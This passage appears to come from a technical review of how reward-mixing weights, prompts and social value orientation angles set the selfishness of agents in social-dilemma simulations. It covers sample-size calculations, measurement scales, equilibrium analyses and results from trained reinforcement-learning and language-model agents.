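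Finally, the lever should change the agent's goals without changing its competence. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Incoherence can be mistaken for selfishness. For example, Han and colleagues' harness records unreadable replies as defections, so a confused model would count as uncooperative. One precaution is to compare methods at equal coherence, as *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does.

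The risk prompts raise a similar doubt, because the fitted learning rate fell from 0.89 with the middle prompt to 0.12 with the boldest. The boldest agents may have both minded attacks less and learned less from them. But an agent that rarely changes location provides little evidence of how it learns, so the fitted rate may be unreliable.

### The same average from different runs

Suppose that one setting of a lever gives 50% cooperation on average. Every run might cooperate about half the time, or half the runs might cooperate fully and the rest not at all. In the second case, the lever changes the chance that a run becomes cooperative, and no single run shows moderate behaviour. A response curve drawn from averages looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to plot the individual runs to tell them apart.

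The difference also affects welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, the all-or-nothing runs give an average penalty of 4, halfway between the penalties for mutual cooperation (2) and mutual defection (6). If both players instead choose at random in every round, all four combinations of moves are equally likely and the average penalty is 4.5.

The two cases also require very different numbers of runs. For all-or-nothing results, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the sample needed in each group. With p₁ and p₂ as the two true cooperation rates and p̄ as their average, it becomes

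n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist. Telling a cooperation rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 1,565 runs per level (3.91 / 0.0025), while telling 50% from 70% takes about 93 (3.72 / 0.04). Five levels with cooperation rates about 5 points apart would need nearly 8,000 runs in total, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

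If every run cooperates about halfway, the result of each run is a percentage, and the formula for comparing two averages applies:

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.842)² / (difference)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 10 percentage points, about 63 runs per level are enough to detect the same 5-point difference. If runs are all-or-nothing, σ is about 50 points, and each level again needs about 1,570 runs.

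Many simulations use far fewer runs. *The Energy Society* (2026) ran each setting with five random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and acknowledges that this limits its statistical power. Ye and colleagues and *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) each used 30 runs. With 30 runs per level, each scored as all or nothing, and a baseline of 50%, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 34 percentage points. Thirty runs are therefore enough to detect a 76-point gap, but too few to distinguish finely spaced levels of misalignment.

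Adding runs has the opposite risk because, as *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) points out, even a slight difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. Simulations are often easy to repeat, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter.

### Why repeated decisions are not separate runs

A hundred-round game between two agents produces 200 decisions, but they don't count as 200 separate observations towards the 1,565 because they depend on one another. With a player as unforgiving as GPT-4, one early betrayal can determine how the rest of the game goes. Sixteen such games would produce 3,200 decisions but little more information than 16 separate observations.

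Treating such decisions as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one simulated network, which amount to one experimental unit observed a million times. The usual remedy is to summarise each run with one number, such as its cooperation rate, and calculate the statistics from those numbers.

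Separate runs can also depend on one another. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) used only three seeds for its 468 runs. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions and starting opinions, so many runs shared a population, and the paper does not treat them as independent replications. But reusing seeds helps when each seed appears once at every level, because comparing the levels seed by seed removes some of the variation between populations.

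### Three strengths of comparability

Two levers are comparable in the weakest sense if a researcher can rank their settings together, from least to most misaligned. This requires only an ordinal scale, one whose numbers give an order. The encyclopedia article *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest) without implying that the steps are equal. Prompts that call an agent slightly, moderately or very selfish give at best an ordinal scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, warns that averages taken on such a scale are wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. In the risk prompts, for example, one step changed θ ten times as much as another.

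A stronger form of comparability requires two levers to produce effects of the same size in one game. If a certain prompt and a certain reward weight both produce 40% cooperation, they match at that point, and enough such matches make a conversion table. Saying that one step on the first lever equals two on the second requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10° to 20° is the same size as the one from 20° to 30°, and one formula converts every reading to Fahrenheit. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval*, notes that nothing similar is known about the distance from "agree" to "strongly agree". Even with a numeric lever such as a steering coefficient, doubling the number doubles the intervention but not necessarily the change in disposition.

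The strongest form requires the match to hold when the game changes. In the four-player game, an agent that keeps a share s of its own reward contributes only if s is below k / 4, where k is the multiplier. At k = 1.6, agents with s = 0.5 and s = 1 both contribute nothing, so a prompted language model that also contributes nothing matches both equally well. Raising k to 2.4 raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent with s = 0.5 now contributes everything and the one with s = 1 still contributes nothing, so the language model can match at most one of them.

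Even the order of settings may change from one game to another, as Han and colleagues found with the selfish and cooperative prompts when they rescaled the penalties. Any method for matching levers therefore needs evidence from several games, or a measure of disposition taken outside the games.

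## Reward-mixing weights in reinforcement-learning agents

Of the four levers, only reward weights have settings with an exact meaning, because the experimenter writes the agent's objective as a formula. A weight of one half, for example, means that the agent's reward includes half of everyone else's gains. The agent's behavior still depends on the game and on which policy the learning algorithm finds.

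### Three formulas for the same preference

Suppose that all n agents in a group have the same weight. Researchers commonly write each agent's mixed reward in one of three ways:

reward exchange = s × own reward + (1 − s) × mean reward of the others

altruism level = (1 − γ) × own reward + γ × group total

added welfare = own reward + α × group total

The first formula comes from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), which interprets it as a contract between the agents. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) uses the second to describe altruistic players, and *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) uses the third. Social value orientation expresses the same trade-off as an angle.

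The group total includes the agent's own reward. In the second formula, a unit that the agent earns therefore counts (1 − γ) + γ = 1, and a unit that anyone else earns counts γ. In the third, the two values are 1 + α and α. The formulas describe the same preference when these ratios match, which gives

α = γ / (1 − γ)  and  s = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

A purely selfish agent has s = 1, γ = 0 and α = 0. An agent that cares only about the group total has s = 1/n and γ = 1, but no finite α describes it, because the third formula always counts the agent's own reward one extra time. If s is below 1/n, the agent gives each other agent's reward more weight than its own.

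Apt and Schäfer prove that converting between α and γ changes neither the equilibria nor the best outcomes, since the two formulas differ only by a positive factor. The factor may still matter in training, because a learning algorithm tuned for one reward scale may do worse at another. Reward exchange only moves rewards between agents, so their sum stays the same, but with seven agents and γ = 1, the mixed rewards add up to seven times the original total.

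### The switch point in the four-player game

In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6, contributing one unit costs the agent 0.6 and brings each of the others 0.4. Under reward exchange, the agent's mixed reward changes by

s × (−0.6) + (1 − s) × 0.4 = 0.4 − s

This is positive only when s is below k / n = 0.4, the threshold used earlier. The group total rises by 0.6, so under the altruism level the change is

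(1 − γ) × (−0.6) + γ × 0.6 = 0.6 × (2γ − 1)

This is positive when γ is above 0.5. Under the third formula, the change is −0.6 + 0.6α, which is positive when α is above 1. The values 0.4, 0.5 and 1 all describe the same agent.

| γ | s | α | What each agent contributes | Average payoff in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | any amount (indifferent) | 1.0 to 1.6 |
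| 0.75 | 0.31 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | infinite | 1 | 1.6 |

Equal steps in γ correspond to unequal steps in the other two parameters. The steps in s shrink from 0.43 to 0.06 down the table, and those in α grow without limit. The choice of formula therefore affects the results of an experiment with evenly spaced settings. The contributing side of the switch covers half of the range of γ from 0 to 1, but only a fifth of the range of s from 1 to 0.25.

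Behaviour jumps at the switch point, so an agent with γ = 0.49 plays exactly like a purely selfish one.

Group size also complicates comparisons, because the same s gives each other player less weight in a larger group. An agent splits the share it gives away among three others in a group of four and among seven in a group of eight. With s = 0.4, a unit earned by another player therefore counts half as much as the agent's own in the smaller group and about a fifth as much in the larger one. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, moving from four players to eight lowers the switch point in s from 0.4 to 0.2, but raises it in γ only from 0.5 to 0.57.

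### Games with a gradual response

The jump occurs because every unit contributed to the pool has the same return, so if the first unit is worth contributing, the last is too. Willis and colleagues describe a pool with diminishing returns, in which contributions up to a certain amount earn a higher multiplier than those above it. Suppose the multiplier is 2.4 for the first half of each agent's unit and 1.6 for the second half. The four agents contribute nothing when s is above 0.6, for a payoff of 1.0 each. They contribute half a unit when s is between 0.4 and 0.6, for 1.7 each, and everything when s is below 0.4, for 2.0 each. Adding more multipliers would divide the jump into more steps.

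A version of the tragedy of the commons that Apt and Schäfer analyse has no steps at all. Each player takes a fraction x of a shared resource and earns x × (1 − the total fraction taken). The group does best when its members together take half. With four players at altruism level γ, solving for the equilibrium gives

total taken = 1 / (1.25 + 0.75γ)

The following figures exclude outcomes in which the players exhaust the resource and all earn nothing. Selfish players take 80% of the resource and achieve 64% of the best possible welfare. At γ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, players take 70%, 62% and 55% of the resource and achieve 85%, 95% and 99% of the best possible welfare. Both measures change by degrees, but most of the welfare gain comes from the first small departures from selfishness.

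Apt and Schäfer add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. They define a game's selfishness level as the smallest α at which some equilibrium is also a social optimum, an outcome with the highest possible total payoff. To calculate it, they consider each way a player could profit by deviating from an optimum and divide the player's gain by the group's loss. The largest of these ratios is the smallest α that makes these deviations unprofitable. If a game has several suitable optima, they use the one that needs the smallest α.

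In the four-player pool, the ratio is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, the switch point found above. In the tragedy of the commons, taking slightly more than the optimal share brings the player a gain proportional to the excess, but lowers group welfare by only the square of the excess. As the excess shrinks, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain, so the ratio grows without limit. The selfishness level is therefore infinite, although α = 1 is enough to reach 95% of the best possible welfare.

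### When the weight does not settle the outcome

Willis and colleagues use a stricter test. They define the self-interest level as the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. A more general version lets agents transfer different shares to different partners, which can resolve some games with smaller transfers.

The two tests agree in the four-player pool, but they can differ even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1.5 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player cooperates, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, which gives it a higher mixed reward if s is below 0.75. If the other player defects, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1.5 and raises the other player's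 by 2.5, so its mixed reward is higher only if s is below 0.625.

When the weight s is between 0.625 and 0.75, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, so two groups of agents with the same weight can behave in opposite ways depending on where they started. The game's selfishness level is α = 0.5, which corresponds to s = 0.75, because that definition requires only one good equilibrium. Its self-interest level is s = 0.625, which corresponds to α = 1.5.

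Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this often gives an infinite value. In one of their examples, two players earn 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. If both choose B, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so this bad outcome remains an equilibrium however much each player cares about the other.

### Lowering self-interest in trained agents

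Researchers cannot calculate the self-interest level in complex games by comparing every policy, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training seven agents in each of two games. In Commons Harvest, apples stop regrowing once a patch is bare. In Clean Up, apples grow only while pollution in a nearby river is below 40%. Agents get no reward for cleaning the river and have to leave the apples to do it.

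Training began with one agent at s = 1, and the researchers gradually increased the group to seven. They then lowered s through nine values, from about 0.77 to 0.14, and trained the same agents for another 9,000 episodes at each. At the first value, an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as another agent's, and at the last, all agents' rewards counted equally. The researchers ran the procedure with five random seeds.

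The test was demanding because the agents started out selfish. If they gave up an established selfish pattern at a given value of s, cooperation was probably the only stable outcome at that value.

The researchers found the value of s with the highest average total reward and compared the other settings with it using a one-sided Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one control. They estimated the threshold as the largest s whose average was not significantly worse, with p = 0.1 as the cut-off. The table gives the average total reward near the threshold, with the standard deviation in brackets.

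| s | Own reward relative to another agent's | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 : 1 | 208 (231) | not listed |
| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 4 : 3 | not listed | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, the reward jumps by 83% between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29. The standard deviations suggest that the runs did not all switch at the same value of s. At s = 0.46 the standard deviation is larger than the average reward, so the seeds must have had very different results. By s = 0.29 all five seeds had recovered. The researchers put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33.

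In Clean Up, the reward climbs by 14% and then 11% before levelling off, and the estimate is 0.25 to 0.29. This game leaves more room for partial cooperation because even selfish agents clean the river when pollution gets bad enough, although cooperative agents typically start earlier. Average behaviour can hide specialisation. In one recorded group, three agents initially shared the cleaning and left whenever apples appeared. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and got all its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

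The thresholds, expressed as altruism levels, are 0.33 to 0.40 for Commons Harvest and 0.40 to 0.50 for Clean Up. The difference between the games is uncertain because it depends on the significance cut-off. In Clean Up, the result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06, so it counted as significantly worse under the cut-off used, 0.1. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, both games would have the same range.

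Agents had also trained longer by the time they reached each lower value of s, so some of the gradual rise in Clean Up could come from the extra training rather than the change in weight. Agents in separate runs at s = 1 never reached cooperation, which suggests that reward exchange has a real effect, but those runs don't show exactly where the threshold is.

### The effect of the starting policy

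In those separate runs, Willis and colleagues started with agents that had learned each game without other players. They trained groups at four settings: s = 1, the estimated self-interest level, a value slightly above its range, and 1/n. Groups at the value above the range also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

The prisoner's dilemma with two switch points suggests why. Above the self-interest level, a selfish equilibrium may still exist. Agents already in it can stay there, while agents that start elsewhere may reach the cooperative equilibrium. The switch point can therefore depend on whether the response curve begins with selfish or inexperienced agents. The study did not run the sequence in reverse, starting with cooperative agents and raising s. That test would show how wide a range of weights permits both outcomes.

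Reward exchange did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where total reward fell slightly as s decreased. Five agents could eat red mushrooms, worth 1 to the eater, green ones, worth 2 split among all five, or blue ones, worth 3 split among the other four. Eating a mushroom made more of that colour grow. As described earlier, green mushrooms were the better choice even for a selfish agent, and these agents had already learned to eat them at s = 1.

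The gradual increase in group size probably made this possible. A green mushroom gives each agent 2 / n, which is 2 for an agent alone but 0.4 in a group of five, so its value is easier to discover in a small group. The agents that settled on the selfish crop, red mushrooms, had started in the full group.

When the researchers mixed policies from the two kinds of training, total welfare was highest with one selfish policy in the group. The game therefore fails the first condition for a social dilemma, that cooperating always raises total welfare. The weight changed the agents' objective as intended, but the game had no conflict for it to resolve. Exchanging rewards may have made learning harder by weakening the link between an agent's own actions and its reward.

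### Why more altruism can make the worst case worse

Altruism can also stabilise bad outcomes that selfish players would abandon. Chen and colleagues study this using the price of anarchy. In games where players minimise costs, this is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. A value of 1 means every equilibrium is optimal.

One of their examples is a cost-sharing game, in which players choose facilities and everyone using a facility pays an equal part of its cost. Suppose four players with γ = 0.5 all use a facility that costs 8, so each pays 2. Another facility would serve them equally well for 1. A player who switches alone pays 1 and saves 1, but the total cost rises from 8 to 9 because the other three still pay for the first facility. The player gives its saving and the rise in total cost equal weight, so it has no reason to switch. A selfish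 player would switch, and the others would then gain by following until all four shared the cheaper facility.

The table gives the largest possible price of anarchy for four classes of game when all players have the same altruism level.

| Class of game | Formula | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-sharing with n players | n / (1 − γ) | n | 2n | unlimited |
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4γ) / (2 + γ) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
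| Valid utility | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one facility each from a common list | 4 / (3 + γ) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

In linear congestion games, such as simple models of road traffic, each user's cost for a facility rises linearly with the number of users. In valid utility games, players choose resources to increase their payoffs, each additional resource adds less to welfare, and every player earns at least what it adds to the total. The ratio for these games is the best total payoff divided by the total payoff at the worst equilibrium.

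More altruism therefore worsens the worst case in the first two classes, leaves it unchanged in the third and improves it in the fourth. Chen and colleagues explain the worsening by noting that one player's move can affect many others. An altruistic player gives more weight to the harm its move would cause, so it stays put in situations that a selfish player would leave.

In the fourth class, moving one player at a time is enough to improve any wasteful arrangement, and a fully altruistic player will make such a move. In the cost-sharing example, several players must move to improve the arrangement. The gain in the fourth class disappears if players may randomise, because the worst case is then at least 2 at every altruism level.

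The best equilibrium improves more reliably. Chen and colleagues prove that in linear congestion games with altruism level γ, its cost is at most 2 / (1 + γ) times the optimum, a limit that falls from 2 to 1 as players become fully altruistic. In cost-sharing games with four players, the limit falls from about 2.08 to 1. These results cover the most extreme game in each class, so they don't predict what happens in a typical simulation, but they do show that a higher altruism level doesn't guarantee a better collective result.

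### From the objective to the learned policy

Even with a suitable objective, the learning algorithm may not find the best policy for it. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained two agents in a harder version of Clean Up, where attempts to clean failed half the time. When both agents received the group's average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, in all ten runs one agent cleaned and the other only harvested. Together they earned 0.18 per time step.

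A different reward formula, with less weight on the agent's own reward and a preference for equality, yielded 0.31, and both agents cleaned in nine of its ten runs. The first pair's objective was to maximise the total, and a much higher total was available, so their shortfall came from learning rather than from their objective. An observer who judged alignment by the outcome would have underestimated how aligned the first pair was.

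Willis and colleagues found a similar shortfall in Commons Harvest. Even after the seven agents recovered, they collected less than one trained agent did alone. At s = 1/7, they would all have been better off if six had stayed idle and let the seventh harvest. In the separate runs for both games, groups trained at the self-interest level did slightly better than groups trained on the team total. A larger share of its own reward may give an agent a clearer signal of which actions worked.

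Wei and colleagues also varied the weight on an agent's own reward from 0.9 to 0.1 in Clean Up, with a fixed preference for equality and ten runs at each setting. As the weight fell, the agents spent more time cleaning and shared the work more evenly, but at the lowest settings both the equality of rewards and the sharing of work collapsed. With two agents, a weight of 0.5 values both rewards equally, so the lowest settings made each agent value the other's reward more than its own. This also moves the agents away from collective welfare, in the opposite direction from selfishness.

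### Mixed rewards for language-model agents

Researchers can also vary the reward mix when they train a language model with reinforcement learning. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models on either their own reward or the sum of both players' rewards. Models from several families that were trained on their own reward ended up playing greedily in three games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which all of them had started out more cooperative.

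One of the games, Trust-and-Split, requires communication. Each of two players privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 instead of 1. The players exchange messages and then each propose how many coins to take. Their joint payoff is highest if they are honest and the player who values the coins more takes them all.

Piche and colleagues trained greedy agents on their own reward and cooperative agents on the sum of both agents' rewards. Two greedy agents playing together earned 27.5 each per round, while two cooperative agents earned 49.9 each. When a cooperative agent played a greedy one, the cooperative agent earned only 17.5 and the greedy agent 50.6. This is a poor result for anyone the cooperative agent represents, but it is consistent with the agent's objective because the pair's total of 68.1 is higher than the 55.0 that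 two greedy agents earn.

For two players, the two reward formulas correspond to s = 1 and s = 0.5. Piche and colleagues did not train agents at weights in between, so their results don't show whether language models' behavior would change gradually or abruptly.

Their main method, Advantage Alignment, produces cooperation in a different way. It keeps each agent's own reward but adds a term to the learning rule. The term encourages actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done well, and discourages them when the agent has done badly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with this term earned an average of 2.96 per round, compared with 1.0 without it. A reward weight therefore fully describes an agent's objective only if the learning rule does not itself encourage helping others.

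*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses supervised learning instead of searching for a good policy. The researchers calculated the best decisions under a stated preference formula, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to reproduce them. A formula with an adjustable weight could supply training data for any intermediate setting, but they created only two types of agent, one self-interested and one moral.

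## Social value orientation angles

Social value orientation (SVO) is how a person weighs other people's gains against their own. Psychologists express it as an angle on a graph with the person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. Caring only about one's own payoff is 0°, valuing both equally is 45°, and caring only about the other's is 90°. Negative angles describe someone who wants the other to lose. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the angle to set an agent's goal, but they put it into the reward formula in different ways, so 45° can describe different agents in different studies.

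### The slider measure

The standard test for people, the SVO slider measure, consists of six choices. Each offers nine ways to allocate points between oneself and another person. In one, the options run from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. In another, the chooser always gets 85 and decides whether the other gets 15, 85 or something in between. The score is

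SVO angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

Subtracting 50 moves the origin of the graph to the middle of the payoff range. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), which applies the test to language models, lists the usual bands. Angles below −12.04° count as competitive, −12.04° to 22.45° as individualist, 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, and above 57.15° as altruistic.

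The boundaries fall at odd places because the six choices cover only part of the circle. Someone who always picks the most generous option keeps 70 points on average and gives 86.7, which scores 61.39° rather than 90°. Someone who always maximises the joint payoff scores between 37.09° and 52.91°. The altruistic band starts halfway between 52.91° and 61.39°. An angle from this test is therefore on a different scale from an angle in a reward formula.

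### The angle as a weighted sum

The simpler of the two main reward formulas comes from McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*:

adjusted reward = cos θ × own reward + sin θ × mean reward of the others

Geometrically, this projects the pair of rewards onto a line at angle θ. It has the same form as reward exchange, in which an agent keeps a share s of its own reward, and the two describe the same preference when

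tan θ = (1 − s) / s

In the four-player pool with a multiplier of 1.6, contributing one unit changes an agent's adjusted reward by −0.6 cos θ + 0.4 sin θ. This change is positive only when tan θ is above 1.5, or θ is above about 56.3°, which is the same switch point as s = 0.4. At 45° the change is −0.14, so an agent that the literature calls prosocial still contributes nothing.

An angle of 45° gives equal weight to the agent's own reward and to the average reward of the others, so in a group of four, each of the other three counts only a third as much as the agent itself. To count every player equally in a group of n, an agent needs an angle of arctan(n − 1), which is 45° for two players, 71.6° for four and 80.5° for seven. Above that angle, it values each of the others more than itself.

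The table converts some angles and lists the score an agent with each angle would get on the slider measure if it always chose the option with the highest weighted sum.

| Angle θ in the formula | Equivalent s | Slider score | Contribution to the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | −7.82° to 7.82° | 0 |
| 20° | 0.73 | 7.82° | 0 |
| 30° | 0.63 | 37.09° | 0 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 37.09° to 52.91° | 0 |
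| 50° | 0.46 | 52.91° | 0 |
| 60° | 0.37 | 52.91° | 1 |
| 71.6° | 0.25 | 61.39° | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 61.39° | 1 |

The slider score changes in jumps because a weighted sum is nearly always highest at one end of the range of options. Agents at 50° and 60° get the same score, although one contributes nothing and the other contributes everything. The test would therefore be a poor manipulation check for these agents, though it is a fine-grained measure for people.

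In the 2022 study, McKee and colleagues trained agents at 0° and 45° in a two-player game called Coins. A player scores 1 for taking any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour deducts 2 from the other player's score. Under the weighted sum, taking such a coin is worthwhile only below about 26.6° (where tan θ = 0.5). The 45° agents learned to leave those coins alone and raised their joint score, while the score of the 0° agents stayed around zero. The 101 people who played with the agents gave the 45° agents an average warmth rating of 2.52 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.75 for the 0° agents. In the four-player pool, however, agents at 45° defect.

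### The angle as a target

An earlier formula treats the angle as a target for the outcome. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the realised reward angle, which is the arctangent of the others' mean reward divided by the agent's own. They then subtract a penalty for missing the target:

adjusted reward = own reward − w × |target angle − realised angle|

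The weight w sets how much the gap matters. Because most steps of the games give no reward, the rewards are smoothed over time before the angle is calculated.

The realised angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, not their size. If all four players keep their units, each earns 1.0 and the angle is 45°. If all four contribute, each earns 1.6 and the angle is still 45°. An agent with a 45° target meets it in both cases, so the penalty does not favour the better outcome.

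An agent can also approach a high target angle by lowering its own payoff. Suppose players in the pool can destroy their unit instead of keeping or contributing it. The table shows the options for an agent with a 90° target when the other three players keep their units. It uses w = 2 and measures angles in radians for the penalty.

| Choice | Own payoff | Others' average | Realised angle | Penalty formula | Weighted sum |
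|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1.0 | 1.0 | 45.0° | −0.57 | 1.0 |
| Contribute | 0.4 | 1.4 | 74.1° | −0.16 | 1.4 |
| Destroy | 0 | 1.0 | 90.0° | 0 | 1.0 |

Under the penalty formula, the "altruist" does best by destroying its unit, which helps nobody. Under the weighted sum, it contributes.

Something similar seems to happen in trained agents. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used the penalty formula at five angles in nine games. The total return of all agents is shown here for five of those games.

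| Game (number of agents) | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins (2) | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Mushrooms (5) | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 |
| Gift Refinement (5) | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |
| Clean Up (7) | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest: Open (7) | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |

Returns rose at every step in five of the nine games. In all three versions of the harvesting game, they fell between 0° and 45° and then more than tripled at 67.5°. Guo and colleagues explain that agents may leave apples for others to take, and in extreme cases pick none. The dips are small and reported without any measure of spread, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The results at 90°, the top of the scale, are stronger evidence that agents held back more than was good for the group. In Harvest: Open, the 90° agents left about 38 apples standing, compared with 24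 for agents trained on the group's total reward, but collected 255 in total instead of 420.

The penalty version also has a problem at the lower end of the scale, where "individualistic" agents are partly competitive. With a target of 0°, any gain to the others widens the gap, so the agent benefits when they lose. A weighted sum at 0° ignores the others' rewards. Guo and colleagues also trained agents on their own reward alone, and these earned 39 in Coins and 232 in Mushrooms, compared with 12 and 6 for the 0° agents. Other training settings may have differed between the two sets of runs, but the direction of the difference fits the formula.

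### Why the angle alone does not specify the agent

The target angle sets which division of rewards the agent wants, and w sets how much of its own reward it will give up to get it. At w = 0, the agent is selfish whatever its target angle. In the four-player pool, suppose an agent has a 45° target and the other three contribute. Keeping its unit earns it an extra 0.6 but moves the realised angle from 45° to 28.6°, a gap of 0.286 radians. It therefore keeps the unit if w is below about 2.1 and contributes if w is higher. If the other three keep their units, it keeps its own at any w. A 45° agent with w = 2 is therefore an unconditional defector, while one with w = 3 contributes when everyone else does.

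If a study reports only the angle, readers can't separate its effect from that of the weight w. McKee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both chose w by trying several values on 90° agents and keeping the one with the highest collective return. McKee and colleagues chose 0.2 for their harvesting game and 0.1 for their cleaning game, while Guo and colleagues list 0.5 for their own version of the cleaning game. If 45° has more effect in one of these games than in another, either the game or the weight could be responsible. Each response curve also depends on a weight chosen for 90° agents, and another weight could change the angle at which cooperation begins.

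The penalty formula also makes the agent's effective setting depend on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff in the pool by ten raises the gain from defecting from 0.6 to 6 but leaves the angles unchanged, so the critical w rises from 2.1 to 21. In a factorial experiment varying angle and payoff size, agents would become more selfish as payoffs grew, and researchers would mistake this for an effect of the game. The weighted sum avoids this problem because multiplying all rewards by a constant does not change which action is best.

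Even a formula based on the weighted sum can have a second setting. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, add α times the weighted sum to the agent's ordinary reward. The agent's own reward then counts twice, once outside the weighted sum and once inside it. Applied to current rewards, an angle of 45° with α = 1 gives the same preference as 22.5° in the plain formula, and with α = 0.1 it gives about 4°. (They apply it to running totals, which makes the social part count for more.)

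In Escape Room, one of their games, an agent loses 1 for pulling a lever, but if enough agents pull it together, each agent waiting at the door gets 10. Agents that could see one another's true rewards learned to pull the lever when the social term had a large weight. In another version, agents had to estimate the others' rewards and used a much smaller weight, which had been chosen by tuning. They reached only about half the best possible return. Mohamed and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the small weight, which still made pulling the lever a net loss for the agent.

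### Uniform and mixed populations

The 2020 study by McKee and colleagues remains the most detailed test of the penalty formula. Its two games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup, closely resemble the harvesting and river-cleaning games that Willis and colleagues used. McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time for each episode of 1,000 steps. In each game, they trained four uniform populations at each of three angles. They also trained 80 mixed populations, one for each combination of five average angles, four levels of spread (standard deviations of 5.6° to 11.3°) and four random seeds.

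The table gives the average collective return, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Mean angle | HarvestPatch, uniform | HarvestPatch, mixed | Cleanup, uniform | Cleanup, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 (102) | – | −10 (12) | – |
| 15° | – | 553 (575) | – | 0 (6) |
| 30° | – | 659 (107) | – | 2 (2) |
| 45° | 666 (52) | 764 (236) | 1 (2) | 6 (7) |
| 60° | – | 861 (122) | – | 319 (335) |
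| 75° | – | 1,168 (233) | – | 1,939 (561) |
| 90° | 1,553 (248) | – | 564 (235) | – |

In HarvestPatch, returns rose with each increase in the angle in both kinds of population, though the increases between the smaller angles were small compared with the spread. In Cleanup, returns barely changed up to 45°. At 60°, the standard deviation was larger than the mean, which suggests that only some populations had learned to keep the river clean.

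Uniform HarvestPatch populations were much less equal at 90° than at 0° or 45°. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards and 0 means that one agent gets everything, they scored 0.90 at 0°, 0.97 at 45° and 0.29 at 90°. Most of the 90° agents did the work that benefited the group, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards. The four-player pool has a similar outcome. With a 90° target, w = 2 and no option to destroy, an agent contributes if up to two others do, but keeps its unit if all three do, because its own contribution closes the gap to the target by less with each extra contributor. Three agents therefore end up with 1.2 each and the fourth with 2.2, although all four have the same formula.

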